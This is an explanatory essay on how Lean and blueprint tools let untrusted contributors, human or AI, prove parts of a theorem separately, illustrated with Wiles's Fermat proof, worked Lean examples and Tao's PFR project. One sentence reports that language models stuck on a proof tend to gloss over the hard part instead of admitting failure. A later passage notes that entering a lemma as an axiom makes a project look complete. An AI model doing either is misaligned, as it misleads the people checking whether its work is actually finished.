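# Checking Proofs Piece by Piece: Lean Blueprints, Untrusted Contributors and Whether Other Fields Can Do the Same

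## Proofs, proof assistants and contributors nobody vouches for

A mathematical proof is an argument that derives a statement, step by step, from statements that mathematicians already accept. If someone writes the proof as computer code, a program called a proof assistant can check every step mechanically. It can also check the parts of a proof separately, so different people can prove different parts without reading or trusting each other's work. Mathematicians who use Lean, one of these programs, now accept proofs from strangers and AI systems on this basis. Whether software, scientific arguments and policy analyses could work the same way depends on what makes it safe for mathematicians to accept a stranger's proof.

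An axiom is a statement that mathematicians accept without proof as a starting point. A definition fixes what a word means. For example, an integer is even if it equals 2 times some integer. A theorem is a statement that has a proof, and a lemma is a theorem proved mainly to help prove a bigger one. "The sum of two even numbers is even" could be a lemma. To prove it, note that if a = 2k and b = 2m, then a + b = 2k + 2m = 2(k + m), which is 2 times an integer. The last equality uses the distributive law, which has its own proof from the axioms, but nobody writing for human readers would mention that step.

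Research mathematicians don't go back to the axioms either. They treat the published literature as a library, as Granville (2023) describes it in *Accepted proofs*, quoting what is already there and proving only what they add.

### How mathematicians check a long proof

*Desperately seeking mathematical truth* (Nathanson, 2008) argues that many important theorems have only sketches of proofs, which a handful of experts understand and vouch for. Nathanson is attacking the ideal that checking a proof is dull, line-by-line work and that "any fool can do this". He points to the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for each of seven famous problems but pays only two years after a solution appears in a refereed journal, and only if the mathematical community has generally accepted it. The wait would be unnecessary if any competent person could tell whether a proof was right.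 He also thinks that most papers in most refereed journals get no real refereeing, because the referee just reads the introduction, glances at the proofs and recommends publication. He offers no count to support this, only his experience as a reader who often finds mistakes.

Granville is much less critical of the system, but his account of his own refereeing is fairly similar. A leading journal sent him a 104-page paper that built on several hundred further pages, all from the previous five years. Although he is an expert in the field and trusted the authors' technical skill enough not to check every detail, the job took him weeks. He defends this practice on the grounds that an expert can recognise the more or less standard parts of an argument, see that they look right, and concentrate on whatever differs from earlier proofs. William Thurston observed in *On proof and progress in mathematics*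 (1994) that people are usually not very good at checking formal correctness but are quite good at sensing where a proof might be weak.

This sort of reading can easily miss an assumption that an author states once, early in a paper, and means to hold throughout. If somebody later quotes a theorem from the middle of that paper word for word, without the assumption, a careful outsider who looks up the theorem will find that the quotation matches. An expert may have a feeling that the result cannot hold so generally, and according to Granville, that feeling is a large part of what journals rely on.

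The best-known case of a long proof being checked is Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is a whole number greater than 2. Wiles worked on it for seven years, mostly in secret, and announced a proof at the end of three lectures in Cambridge on June 21–23, 1993. He submitted some 200 pages to a journal, whose editor divided them among six reviewers, as Peter Brown recounts in Nautilus' *How Math's Most Famous Proof Nearly Broke* (2015). One of the six, Nick Katz, spent two months checking every logical step of his portion with a colleague, Luc Illusie. When they could not follow something, Katz emailed Wiles, and Wiles sent a fix. In late August, Wiles sent an explanation that did not satisfy them.

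The problem was in a construction called an Euler system, which Wiles needed to bound the size of an algebraic object. In *Modular elliptic curves and Fermat's Last Theorem*, Wiles (1995) recalls that the questions from Katz and Illusie led him to the problem, and that by the autumn he could see that the construction was "incomplete and possibly flawed". He tried to repair it alone and then with his former student Richard Taylor. On September 19, 1994, he saw that an approach he had dropped three years earlier would work instead. Faltings (1995) writes in *The Proof of Fermat's Last Theorem by R. Taylor and A. Wiles* that the new argument goes around the gap rather than closing it. The repaired proof came out in May 1995 as two papers totaling 129 pages.

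Most of what Wiles had presented in Cambridge survived. Rubin (1994), in *update on Fermat's Last Theorem*, told colleagues that the overall outline was similar and that the long new manuscript contained the other ideas from the lectures. But for more than a year there was no proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, because one necessary step was missing. The editor had already divided the checking into parts, but he could give them only to specialists, who had to question Wiles and decide when his answers were good enough.

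This was also about as much attention as a manuscript ever gets. Fourteen years after the repair, Nathanson was still asking how many mathematicians had checked the whole proof, and he called its acceptance a political consensus. That seems too harsh, since number theorists have reworked and refined the method several times, but people outside the field still have to take their word that the proof is correct.

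### What Lean does with a proof

A proof assistant is a program that takes statements and proofs written as code and checks every proof mechanically. Lean is one of several, and the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) dates its introduction to 2013. Formalizing an ordinary statement or proof means rewriting it as code of this kind. According to Lean's official textbook, every rule of inference and every step of a calculation needs a justification from earlier definitions and theorems, all the way down to the axioms. A small part of the program, the kernel, decides whether a proof meets this standard, without using any information about who wrote it.

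Here is the lemma about even numbers in Lean:

```lean
theorem sum_of_evens (a b : Int) (ha : ∃ k, a = 2 * k) (hb : ∃ m, b = 2 * m) :
    ∃ n, a + b = 2 * n := by
  obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := hb
  exact ⟨k + m, by rw [hk, hm, Int.mul_add]⟩
```

The first two lines state that if two integers a and b are each twice some integer (the symbol ∃ means "there is"), then a + b is twice some integer n. Everything after `by` is the proof. The two `obtain` lines name the halves of a and b, and the last line gives k + m as the value of n and proves the equation with three substitutions. The third, `Int.mul_add`, is the distributive law. Lean rejects the proof if this step is left out, although no mathematician would.

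Formal proofs run longer than written ones partly because written proofs leave out routine steps and assume, in the words of Thomas Hales, whom Granville quotes, "an enormous amount of context". Another reason is that an author on paper can cite centuries of published work, whereas a theorem is available in Lean only once someone has formalized it. Imperial College London's *A Blueprint for Fermat's Last Theorem* compares explaining the theorem to Lean from nothing with explaining it to Diophantus, the ancient Greek mathematician whose book Fermat was annotating, because you would have to begin by inventing zero and the negative numbers.

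Nobody begins there, because Mathlib, the main community library of mathematics formalized in Lean, already exists. Rothgang's *Introduction to Mathlib* counts 285,000 theorems and 135,000 definitions in it, many of them generated automatically. Van Doorn's *2 million* (2025) announced that the library had reached two million lines of code on October 28, 2025, though a colleague replied that he had heard over 300,000 of them were blank. Mathlib covers most of an undergraduate mathematics degree and parts of several master's courses, but far less than Wiles needed. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London has led a volunteer effort to formalize a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem since 2024, and Anthropic, the company that develops the AI system Claude, reports that Claude has completed a formalization in 13 million lines. Comparing that with the original proof's 129 pages exaggerates the difference,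 because those pages rely on a large literature that Claude also had to formalize.

People seldom write a formal proof in order from the first line to the last, and Lean lets them leave gaps by typing `sorry` where a proof is missing. The Lean community's *Mathlib Manual* describes `sorry` as a temporary placeholder for marking the unfinished parts of a proof while the skeleton around them stays valid code. Other proofs can use the unproved statement immediately, but the gap stays on record. Lean issues a warning, and a one-line command lists the axioms behind any theorem, including a special axiom if any part of the proof relies on `sorry`. Finished work should not depend on this axiom because, according to Lean's official documentation, it "can be used to prove anything".

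If Wiles had written his 1993 argument in Lean, he would have had to leave a `sorry` at the Euler system step or state the bound he needed as an open assumption, however plausible his explanation sounded. Anyone who checked what the final theorem depended on would have found it. This would not have helped him repair the proof, and formalizing the other 200 pages first would have been hopeless in 1993.

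### Reasons to distrust a contributor

An untrusted contributor is a person or an AI system whose work a project accepts only because it passes the check. The project has not assessed the contributor's skill or motives and does not need to, so the term is not an accusation.

A project with no mechanical check has three things to worry about in a contributor. The first is incompetence, where the contributor cannot tell a proof from something that resembles one. In 1908 a prize of 100,000 marks was offered for a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and 621 incorrect attempts arrived in the first year. The second is carelessness, where the contributor could have got it right but did not look closely enough, for example by leaving out an assumption when quoting a theorem. Nathanson recalls that Daniel Gorenstein kept finding mistakes when he reread the papers that made up the classification of the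 finite simple groups, one of the largest joint efforts in mathematics. Gorenstein could always fix the mistakes, but specialists had made them and they had been published.

Granville's way of refereeing is weakest against a contributor who knows about a flaw and wants it to get through. Skipping the standard parts of a proof makes sense as long as honest errors gather in the new parts, but someone who wanted to hide a false step would put it in the most familiar-looking paragraph, because an expert reads that fastest. Language models raise a similar difficulty, whether or not they intend anything. Watkins (2025) remarks in *Proof assistants (part 2)* that when they are stuck on a proof, they tend to gloss over the hard part rather than give up, and a reader without training may not notice.

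A degree or a publication record screens out much of the incompetence, and a second reader catches some of the carelessness. Neither helps much against a capable deceiver, who can be caught only by a full line-by-line reading that hardly anyone has time for. Vetting the author would not have caught the 1993 gap in Wiles's proof either, because he was neither incompetent nor dishonest, and it would be odd to call him careless when he had spent seven years on the problem.

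A stranger can submit a hundred pages in a minute, and a qualified reader then needs weeks to check them. If a large collaboration took contributions from everyone, its most capable members would spend all their time reviewing. It therefore normally limits either who can contribute or how much work it accepts. It may admit only people with a record or a recommendation, which means checking each person once instead of checking their work every time. Or it may spend money or its own experts' time on review, and accept only as much work as those resources allow it to read.

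Lean removes much of that burden, but not all of it. Rothgang counts 770 contributors to Mathlib and 60 reviewers, and only 28 of the reviewers are maintainers, who can accept contributions. Lean has already checked the proofs before the reviewers decide, so they judge what Lean does not settle, such as whether a definition is a good one and whether new material fits with the rest of the library. A project whose definitions and goals are fixed can be much more open to contributors. Watkins writes of Buzzard's project that "nobody has to know how the entire proof works". Its contributors also don't have to know each other.

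Several features of formal proof might account for this. The rules are explicit before anyone starts, and the verdict is a yes or no that does not depend on the reader. Checking a proof takes far less work than finding one. Each step can be checked using only the statements it relies on, without their proofs, and when every step has passed, the theorem holds. A computer program written to meet a specification shares some of these features. A scientific argument or a policy analysis seems to share fewer, because somebody has to judge at least some of its steps. The question is which features remove the need for trust, and which other kinds of work have them or could acquire them.

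## How one proof step is checked without the rest

If you cube an integer n and then subtract n, you always get a multiple of 6. For 2 you get 6, for 3 you get 24, and for 10 you get 990. The proof starts by factoring n³ − n as (n − 1)n(n + 1), which is a product of three consecutive integers. One of any two consecutive integers is even, so the product is divisible by 2. One of any three consecutive integers is a multiple of 3, so the product is also divisible by 3. An integer divisible by both 2 and 3 is a multiple of 6.

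This argument splits into three lemmas and a final step that combines them, and four strangers could each write one part in Lean without reading the others' work. This is safe because of what counts as a proof in Lean.

### Statements as types

In programming, values have types. The number 7 is an integer, "seven" is a piece of text, and a function that squares integers has the type "integer to integer". A type checker rejects a program that tries to square a piece of text. Lean extends this to mathematics by treating a statement as a type and a proof of it as a term (a piece of code) of that type. Mejari, Piga and Forgione (2026), in *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs*, explain this to control engineers with a real number ρ. Just as `ρ : ℝ` means that ρ has the type "real number", `h : ρ < 1` means that h has the type "ρ < 1", so h is a proof that ρ is less than 1. A false statement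 such as "2 divides 7" is also a type, but it has no terms.

Logicians call this idea propositions as types, or the Curry–Howard correspondence. A proof of "if P, then Q" is a function that takes any proof of P and returns a proof of Q. A proof of a statement about every integer is also a function. If you apply the lemma about two consecutive integers to the number 7, it returns a proof that 2 divides 6 · 7.

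Checking a proof means checking that a term has the stated type in a given context. The context consists of the variables and assumptions in force at that point, together with the definitions, axioms and theorems that Lean has already accepted. According to *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide to writing a kernel, Lean's kernel works out the type of the proposed proof term and compares it with the claimed type. The kernel can unfold definitions and do calculations before it compares the two types, so they don't have to be written identically.

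People rarely write these terms by hand. The commands after `by` in a Lean proof, called tactics, build the term, and some of them run long searches to do it. Nobody has to trust a tactic, or a language model that chooses the tactics, because the kernel checks the resulting term.

### What four strangers receive

Here are the four statements, with a `sorry` where each proof should go:

```lean
import Mathlib

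theorem two_dvd_pair (k : ℤ) : 2 ∣ (k - 1) * k := by
  sorry

theorem three_dvd_triple (k : ℤ) : 3 ∣ (k - 1) * k * (k + 1) := by
  sorry

theorem six_dvd_of_both (m : ℤ) (h2 : 2 ∣ m) (h3 : 3 ∣ m) : 6 ∣ m := by
  sorry

theorem six_dvd_cube_sub (n : ℤ) : 6 ∣ n ^ 3 - n := by
  sorry
```

The symbol ℤ means the integers, and ∣ means "divides". A contributor who takes `two_dvd_pair` receives only the import line and that statement, and can prove it by treating even and odd k separately. A contributor who takes `three_dvd_triple` also receives a single statement, and can prove it by checking the three possible remainders when k is divided by 3. Neither needs to know about n³ − n or the number 6.

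The stranger proving `six_dvd_of_both` receives an integer m and two assumptions, `h2` and `h3`, which provide integers a and b with m = 2a and m = 3b. Then m = 3m − 2m = 6a − 6b = 6(a − b), so m is a multiple of 6.

The fourth stranger receives `six_dvd_cube_sub` and the other three statements, with their `sorry`s still in place, and can start before anyone has proved the lemmas:

```lean
theorem six_dvd_cube_sub (n : ℤ) : 6 ∣ n ^ 3 - n := by
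  have h : n ^ 3 - n = (n - 1) * n * (n + 1) := by ring
  rw [h]
  exact six_dvd_of_both _
    (dvd_mul_of_dvd_left (two_dvd_pair n) (n + 1))
    (three_dvd_triple n)
```

The `have` line proves the factorisation with `ring`, a tactic for algebraic identities, and `rw` replaces n³ − n with the product. The rest of the proof applies the lemmas. When the kernel reaches `two_dvd_pair n`, it looks up the name in its environment. *Lean4Lean* (2024), which describes a Lean kernel written in Lean, compares the environment to a table that lists declarations by name. The entry for `two_dvd_pair` gives its type, which becomes "2 divides (n − 1)n" when n replaces k. The Mathlib lemma `dvd_mul_of_dvd_left` extends this to the full product, and `three_dvd_triple n` proves that 3 also divides the product. `six_dvd_of_both` takes these two proofs as inputs, so the kernel works out that the result has type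 "6 divides (n − 1)n(n + 1)", which is what remained to prove.

This check is local because it uses only the step itself and the statements the step relies on, not the proofs of those statements. The result is the same whether the proof of `two_dvd_pair` is three lines long, three thousand lines long or still a `sorry`. Under a principle called proof irrelevance, Lean's logic treats any two proofs of the same statement as equal, so replacing one valid proof with another cannot break anything that uses the theorem. According to Lean's official textbook, this is also why Lean can generally check proofs in parallel.

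Mathlib now uses this to save time and memory. In November 2025 the library moved to a system that keeps proofs private to the file they are in. Morrison (2025), in *Mathlib has moved to the new module system*, changed a proof in the middle of the library and got an instant rebuild, because the files that depended on it did not need rechecking. A Lean developer reported in the same discussion that the memory needed to build or open Mathlib had fallen by 48 percent, partly because Lean loaded less private material.

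*Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a website that hands out tasks in nearly this form, mainly to AI agents. Each task has a description in ordinary language, the necessary imports and a formal statement ending in `:= by sorry`. A submitted proof must have exactly the type of that statement and contain no `sorry` or new axiom. The site compiles the proof with the same versions of Lean and Mathlib that it used for the statement.

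### Why the parts add up to a proof

The kernel's check of the assembly establishes only that 6 divides n³ − n if the three lemmas hold. A composition rule, which states what follows for the whole once every part has passed its own check, allows a project to drop the "if". For formal proofs, the rule is that every theorem in a project follows from the axioms if there are finitely many theorems, each has a proof that passes given the statements it uses, and no chain of dependencies leads from a theorem back to itself.

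To prove the rule, start with any theorem, move to one that its proof uses, and continue in the same way. You can never return to an earlier theorem, and there are only finitely many, so you must end at a theorem that uses no others. Put it first in a list, then repeat with the theorems not yet listed, adding each one you end at to the end of the list. In the finished list, each theorem comes after everything it uses.

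The proof of the first theorem on the list uses no other theorem, so the first theorem follows from the axioms alone. Suppose that the first k theorems on the list follow from the axioms. The proof of the next theorem shows that it holds if the theorems used in the proof hold, and those are all among the first k, so it also follows from the axioms. By induction, every theorem on the list follows from the axioms. In the example, the three lemmas can come in any order, and the assembly comes last.

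In terms of types, the assembly amounts to a function that takes proofs of the three lemmas and returns a proof that 6 divides n³ − n. You apply the function to the three proofs once the other strangers have delivered them. Lean handles a `have` line inside a single proof the same way, by turning the rest of the proof into a function and applying it to the proof of the intermediate result.

Chen and colleagues built their site around this rule. A proof there can import theorems that nobody has proved yet, and the site marks the larger theorem as proved once all of them are proved. This works only if one agent proves exactly the statement that another agent used, so nobody can edit a statement on the site after it is published.

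The condition about circular chains is easy to overlook because every local check can pass even when it is violated. For example, the claims that 5 divides n³ − n and that 5 divides (n − 1)n(n + 1) for every n are both false, since n = 2 gives 6, but each follows from the other by one line of algebra. If two contributors each received the other's claim as a lemma with `sorry` in place of its proof, both could submit proofs that pass.

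Lean does not accept the two proofs together. According to Lean's documentation, the kernel checks each declaration and then adds it to the environment, in a linear order, even when Lean prepares several at the same time. A proof can use only what is already in the environment, so the kernel would reject whichever of the two claims came first, because its proof cites a theorem that has not been added yet. Anyone who puts the two files together will therefore find the circle, if nobody has found it earlier by comparing their dependencies.

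The proof of a single theorem could also rely on that same theorem. Lean's reference manual warns that unrestricted recursion would permit proofs of the form "proposition P is true because proposition P is true". Lean lets a proof refer to the theorem it is proving only when Lean can establish that the chain of references ends. For example, a proof by induction may use case n to prove case n + 1, because the chain stops at the smallest case.

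### A lemma that nobody can prove

Suppose the person who planned the project finds `six_dvd_of_both` too narrow and replaces it with a general lemma:

```lean
theorem mul_dvd_of_both (a b m : ℤ) (ha : a ∣ m) (hb : b ∣ m) : a * b ∣ m := by
  sorry
```

With a = 2 and b = 3, the lemma gives what the assembly needs, and the assembly passes again after a small change to its last lines. But the lemma is false. If a, b and m are all 2, then a and b both divide m, but their product, 4, does not.

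The stranger who receives this task will never find a proof, because none exists unless Lean's logic is inconsistent. Even if the other three tasks are finished, the final theorem still depends on a `sorry`, which Lean reports. A bad split like this wastes work, but it cannot make a false theorem pass as proved.

The stranger does have a way out, which is to prove the opposite:

```lean
theorem not_mul_dvd_of_both : ¬ ∀ a b m : ℤ, a ∣ m → b ∣ m → a * b ∣ m := by
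  intro h
  have h4 := h 2 2 2 (dvd_refl 2) (dvd_refl 2)
  norm_num at h4
```

The proof assumes the general claim, applies it to 2, 2 and 2, and derives that 2 · 2 divides 2, which `norm_num` refutes by calculation. The planner can repair the lemma by adding the assumption that a and b have no common factor greater than 1. The assembly must then also supply the fact that 2 and 3 have no such factor. The proofs of `two_dvd_pair` and `three_dvd_triple` do not need to change.

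Chen and colleagues report a real case of this, from a project on the Sensitivity Conjecture, which Hao Huang proved in 2019. In the form they use, the conjecture is that if you choose more than half of the corners of an n-dimensional cube, at least one of them has √n or more neighbours among the others you chose. One agent proposed a proof that relied on an unproved theorem called `gotsman_linial`, and a second agent disproved that theorem. The first agent then added a missing boundary condition, and the corrected version completed that branch of the proof.

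While a false lemma is open, a finished assembly is no evidence for the final theorem. You can use `mul_dvd_of_both` to derive that 4 divides 2, which is a contradiction, and anything follows from a contradiction, including the false claim that 5 always divides n³ − n. If the stranger working on `three_dvd_triple` had also received the false lemma, they could have used it to finish their own task. Their proof would have passed, then become worthless when the lemma was corrected. That is a good reason to give contributors only the statements they need.

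### Where a local check reaches further

You can change a theorem's proof without affecting the theorems that use it, but changing a definition usually does affect them. *Lean Atlas* (Yanahama and Sannai, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of dependency. A theorem has a type dependency on whatever appears in its statement, and a value dependency (for theorems, "proof dependency" is clearer) on whatever appears only in its proof. The type dependencies of `six_dvd_cube_sub` are the integers, powers, subtraction and divisibility, all of which come from Lean or Mathlib. The three lemmas are proof dependencies, so you can understand what the theorem claims without knowing they exist.

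Suppose the project had given the product of three consecutive integers a name:

```lean
def triple (k : ℤ) : ℤ := (k - 1) * k * (k + 1)
```

The second lemma would then state that 3 divides `triple k`. If someone later changes the definition of `triple k` to k(k + 1)(k + 2), the text of the lemma stays the same but its meaning changes. The lemma happens to remain true, but the assembly fails, even though nobody has edited it, because n³ − n no longer equals `triple n` (for n = 1, n³ − n is 0 and `triple n` is 6). If every proof had still passed, Lean would have given no warning, and a person would have had to notice if the new definition was the wrong one.

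How much can be left out this way depends on the project. Yanahama and Sannai started from selected theorems in six Lean projects and discarded every declaration that mattered only through the proof of a theorem. They kept whatever appears in the body of a definition, because it can change what a statement means. In a formalization of Carleson's theorem, a result about Fourier series, the classical version depended on 1,963 of the project's declarations (counting the theorem itself), and only 5 were left. The average reduction for the chosen theorems was between 94 and 99 percent in the three projects that consisted mostly of proofs. It was 27 percent in a project on digital signatures that consisted mostly of definitions. All these figures exclude Lean's standard library and Mathlib, which Yanahama and Sannai take as trusted.

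Mathlib's new system can limit some of the disruption. An author can hide the body of a definition from other files, which then have to rely on the theorems published about it. According to Lean's reference manual, this lets authors replace an algorithm without accidentally breaking other people's code. Morrison hopes to apply the same idea to the real numbers, which Mathlib constructs from certain sequences of fractions. Changing the definitions about those sequences would then require new checks only up to the construction of the reals, not everywhere real numbers appear. Hiding the body protects only the proofs, so anyone who wants to know exactly what a statement means still has to read the body.

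Axioms are harder to contain, and adding one is one way to cheat. The kernel accepts a theorem only with a proof, but according to *Declarations*, it checks only that an axiom's statement is well formed. If the planner had entered `mul_dvd_of_both` as an axiom instead of a theorem with a `sorry`, Lean would not have warned about a missing proof, and the project would have looked complete. In a more drastic example from Lean's textbook, an axiom called `unsound` asserts a contradiction, and the next line uses it to prove 1 = 0.

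Any later proof can use the new axiom without changing the theorem's statement, so a reader won't find the axiom by reading the final theorem or even the assembly. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom a theorem depends on, including those inherited from lemmas. Mejari and colleagues ran it on every theorem in their paper and found only Lean's three standard axioms, which cover ordinary mathematical reasoning. The fourth stranger can have the assembly checked while the lemmas are still unproved, but someone has to run the command again once all four parts are in place.

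## How a blueprint cuts a proof into tasks

Before the four strangers could start on n³ − n, somebody had to write their four statements. A research theorem can need hundreds of statements, and many of them appear in the original paper only as half a sentence within a proof. Lean projects often organise this work with a blueprint, a written plan that splits a formalization into definitions, lemmas and theorems and records what each one depends on and whether it is finished. The plan can be drawn as a graph, with these items as nodes and their dependencies as edges.

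Many projects use leanblueprint, a tool by the mathematician Patrick Massot. Its documentation on PyPI, *Lean blueprints*, traces it to a 2020 project on sphere eversion, the theorem that you can turn a sphere inside out without creasing it if the surface may pass through itself.

### From a text to a coloured graph

Blueprint authors write in LaTeX, the typesetting language that mathematicians use for papers, and add a few special commands. `\lean` names the matching definition or theorem in the Lean code. `\uses` lists the nodes that a statement or proof relies on, and `\leanok` marks a statement or proof as formalized. The leanblueprint tool turns this text into a PDF, a web page and a dependency graph, with rectangles for definitions and ellipses for lemmas and theorems.

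A good small example comes from the Polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture, which Terence Tao and three colleagues proved in November 2023. Roughly, the conjecture is that if a set of binary strings hardly grows when you add all pairs of its members, then you can cover it with a few shifted copies of a set that is closed under addition and no larger than the original. Tao started a project to formalize the proof. *Blog post "tour" of project* (Tao, 2023) directed people to a guide on his blog, *Formalizing the proof of PFR in Lean4 using Blueprint* (November 18, 2023), which follows a node called `ruzsa-nonneg`. Volunteers finished the formalization 17 days later, according to *Project completed! Thoughts and reflections?* (Tao, 2023).

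The proof of the conjecture uses entropy, a number H[X] that measures how unpredictable a random quantity X is. The Ruzsa distance between X and Y is

d[X; Y] = H[X′ − Y′] − H[X′]/2 − H[Y′]/2,

where X′ and Y′ are independent copies of X and Y. The lemma `ruzsa-nonneg` states that this distance is never negative, which is not obvious from a formula with two minus signs in front of entropies. It follows from a single other lemma, `ruzsa-diff`, which states that |H[X] − H[Y]| ≤ 2d[X; Y]. An absolute value is at least 0, so 2d[X; Y] is at least 0, and so is d[X; Y]. Slightly simplified, the finished entry in the blueprint looks like this:

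```latex
\begin{lemma}[Distance nonnegative]
  \label{ruzsa-nonneg}
  \uses{ruz-dist-def}
  \lean{rdist_nonneg}
  \leanok
  If $X, Y$ are $G$-valued random variables, then $d[X;Y] \geq 0$.
\end{lemma}

\begin{proof}
  \uses{ruzsa-diff}
  \leanok
  Immediate from Lemma \ref{ruzsa-diff}.
\end{proof}
```

The statement uses only the definition of Ruzsa distance, and the proof uses only `ruzsa-diff`, so someone could do this task without knowing anything about entropy.

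The tool works out the status of each node from the `\leanok` marks on that node and on the nodes it uses:

| Status | Colour | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Not ready to state | orange border | An author has added `\notready`, usually because the text needs more work |
| Ready to state | blue border | Everything the statement uses already has a Lean version |
| Stated | green border | The statement has a `\leanok` mark |
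| Ready to prove | blue inside | Everything the statement and the proof use has been stated in Lean |
| Proved | green inside | The proof has a `\leanok` mark |
| Fully proved | dark green inside | The node and all the lemmas behind it have proofs |

Suppose the project has nothing in Lean yet. Once someone defines Ruzsa distance and marks the definition, the border of `ruzsa-nonneg` turns blue. A volunteer can then write the statement of `ruzsa-nonneg` in Lean with `sorry` as the proof, which turns the border green. If `ruzsa-diff` also has a Lean statement by then, the inside of `ruzsa-nonneg` turns blue and anyone can take on the proof. The inside turns green when that proof is done, even if `ruzsa-diff` still has a `sorry`.

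Green therefore means that a proof has passed a local check. Dark green, which Massot (2024) added later in *blueprint changes*, means that the composition rule applies. Plain green matters for a long project. Yaël Dillies, who had set up Tao's project, commented in a discussion that Han (2023) opened in *CFP* about improving the tool. Dillies said that if green required every earlier proof, Buzzard would never see Fermat's Last Theorem turn green during his five-year grant, and added that people fairly often prove the consequences of a big theorem before anyone has formalized the theorem itself.

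### Deciding where to cut

Tao recalled in the discussion that Han started that he began the blueprint for his project by writing everything out again by hand, then realised about halfway through that he could paste in large parts of his own paper and edit them. He could finish most of the blueprint before the Lean work because the proof was short and elementary. For a larger project, Tao (2023) expected the blueprint and the Lean work to proceed in parallel, and thought the blueprint would need a significant group of people with somewhat different skills from those needed for Lean.

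The blueprint for a project on Brownian motion, a mathematical model of continuous random movement, must make sense without the context that a paper's readers have. In *Writing the blueprint*, Degenne (2025) tells contributors to expect readers who start at one lemma and can use only Mathlib and earlier nodes. A single textbook theorem therefore becomes many statements, and each proof must name every lemma it uses. Where a book has "since X has property P", the blueprint should also name the lemma that proves it. Degenne then writes the Lean statements with `sorry` in place of proofs and turns them into tasks that volunteers can claim on GitHub, a site for sharing code.

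The person dividing the proof also has to know Mathlib well. A book may devote a page to a lemma that Mathlib already has, and then rely on a fact that nobody has formalized. Degenne also asks authors to write "almost surely", the form used in Mathlib's definitions, instead of describing an exceptional set of measure zero.

If a blueprint divides a proof too coarsely, the hard part stays hidden inside one node. Gouëzel (2024) found this when he improved a constant in Tao's theorem from 11 to 9. The blueprint said only that the continuity of a quantity was clear from the definition, but Gouëzel had to deal with a logarithm of x/y that is not continuous everywhere. He thought "an easy exercise" would have been a fairer description. A specialist like him can fill such a gap, but a beginner who picked the task because it looked trivial might get stuck.

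Splitting a proof into very small pieces also creates extra work, because somebody has to record all the dependencies. Degenne's project had many small lemmas that followed immediately from a definition, and authors did not bother to list them each time they used them, so the graph filled with nodes that nothing else seemed to depend on. He proposed grouping these lemmas under one artificial lemma for each definition, which later proofs could cite. This makes the graph easier to read, but it no longer shows which of the small lemmas a proof uses.

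It is usually useful to separate out any lemma that makes sense without the rest of the project. When Tao was filling in one of the last gaps in his formalization, he needed a simple lemma that relied on nothing specific to the project, and Johan Commelin supplied it in a few minutes. Another self-contained lemma took much more effort, but its author could still work on it independently. People who knew Lean could do either task without downloading the project. Tao called this separation of work "decoupling". It also lets mathematicians who understand the whole proof work on the blueprint without learning Lean.

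Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected 53 blueprints to train a program that suggests useful lemmas to AI provers. The blueprints have 3,805 nodes and 4,651 edges in total. The median blueprint has 35 nodes, and the sizes range from 6 to 525. The largest covers the prime number theorem (which describes how often prime numbers occur) and related results. The Brownian motion project has 458 nodes and Tao's has 218. About 72 percent of all nodes had a formal version, and 14 of the projects were completely formalized.

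These graphs have about 1.2 edges per node, compared with 24 in the graph the same researchers extracted from Mathlib. Fifty-three connected graphs with a total of 3,805 nodes would need at least 3,752 edges, so the blueprints are not far above the minimum. The low number of edges partly reflects good cutting, since many nodes rely on only one or two others, as `ruzsa-nonneg` does. But authors also leave edges out. Tao removed some links to basic definitions because they cluttered the picture, whereas the Mathlib graph includes every definition that a proof mentions.

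An AI system can also divide a proof into tasks. *Goedel-Architect* describes one that drafts a blueprint, sends the open lemmas to a prover in parallel, and revises the graph when the prover fails on some of them.

### When a statement has to change

Even with careful planning, some statements turn out to be wrong or inconvenient after other people have built on them. How much work this causes depends on the change. If `ruzsa-diff` were true only with 3d[X; Y] on the right instead of 2d[X; Y], the proof of `ruzsa-nonneg` would need a small edit. Its statement would stay the same, so nobody who had used `ruzsa-nonneg` would have to change their own proofs.

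An extra assumption can affect more of the proof. If `ruzsa-diff` turned out to hold only for random quantities with finitely many values, whoever maintains `ruzsa-nonneg` would have to find another proof or add the same assumption to its statement. If they added the assumption, everyone who uses `ruzsa-nonneg` would face the same choice. A new definition of Ruzsa distance would affect every statement about distance at once, as the change to `triple` did on a small scale.

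For this reason it makes sense for experts to settle the definitions before they hand out many proofs. If they can't do that yet, they can agree on a few basic lemmas about the object and let other people work from those. Tao explained in the same discussion that the `\leanok` mark on a statement means the Lean statement is satisfactory and not a placeholder. A program can easily test whether a statement compiles, but testing whether it is the statement people want is much harder.

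### Text and code that drift apart

With leanblueprint, people maintain the LaTeX text and the Lean code separately. The tool has a command that checks whether every Lean name in the text exists, but the tool does not inspect the proofs. A node therefore turns green when someone marks its proof as done, even if the proof contains a `sorry`, and the graph's edges stay the same when someone rewrites a Lean proof to use different lemmas. As of December 2023, the tool did not check the graph for cycles either, although Massot said this would be easy to add.

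None of this can make Lean accept a false theorem, since Lean does not read the blueprint. But volunteers can waste time on a lemma that no longer matters, and a project can look more finished than it is. After improving the constant, Gouëzel listed the axioms behind his new theorem and found that it depended on a `sorry`. All the project's main theorems had depended on a `sorry` since an earlier change to the code.

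Massot kept the text separate from the Lean code so that mathematicians who know no Lean could write and maintain blueprints, and gradually turn existing papers into them. Mario Carneiro, a Lean developer, objected that people should not have to mark finished proofs by hand when a program could do it. Newer tools try to address both concerns by keeping the readable text and taking each proof's status from the code.

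*LeanArchitect* (Zhu, Monticone and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool of this kind. Users put a `@[blueprint]` tag on a theorem or definition in the Lean file and can write the explanation in ordinary language beside it. The tool then traces what the statement and proof use until it reaches other tagged items, and records these dependencies as the graph's edges. It also marks a proof as unfinished if it contains `sorry`, but a proof that only uses an unproved lemma counts as done, as in the older tool. The output is LaTeX, which leanblueprint turns into the usual web page and graph.

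The prime number theorem project switched to LeanArchitect in January 2026, after about a day of work by the tool's developers. The new graph soon helped Tao find a mistake in the statement of a lemma connected with a problem of Paul Erdős. An AI system had proved the lemma, but the graph showed that the proof used none of the surrounding lemmas, which was suspicious. The statement was valid Lean, but it turned out to be wrong.

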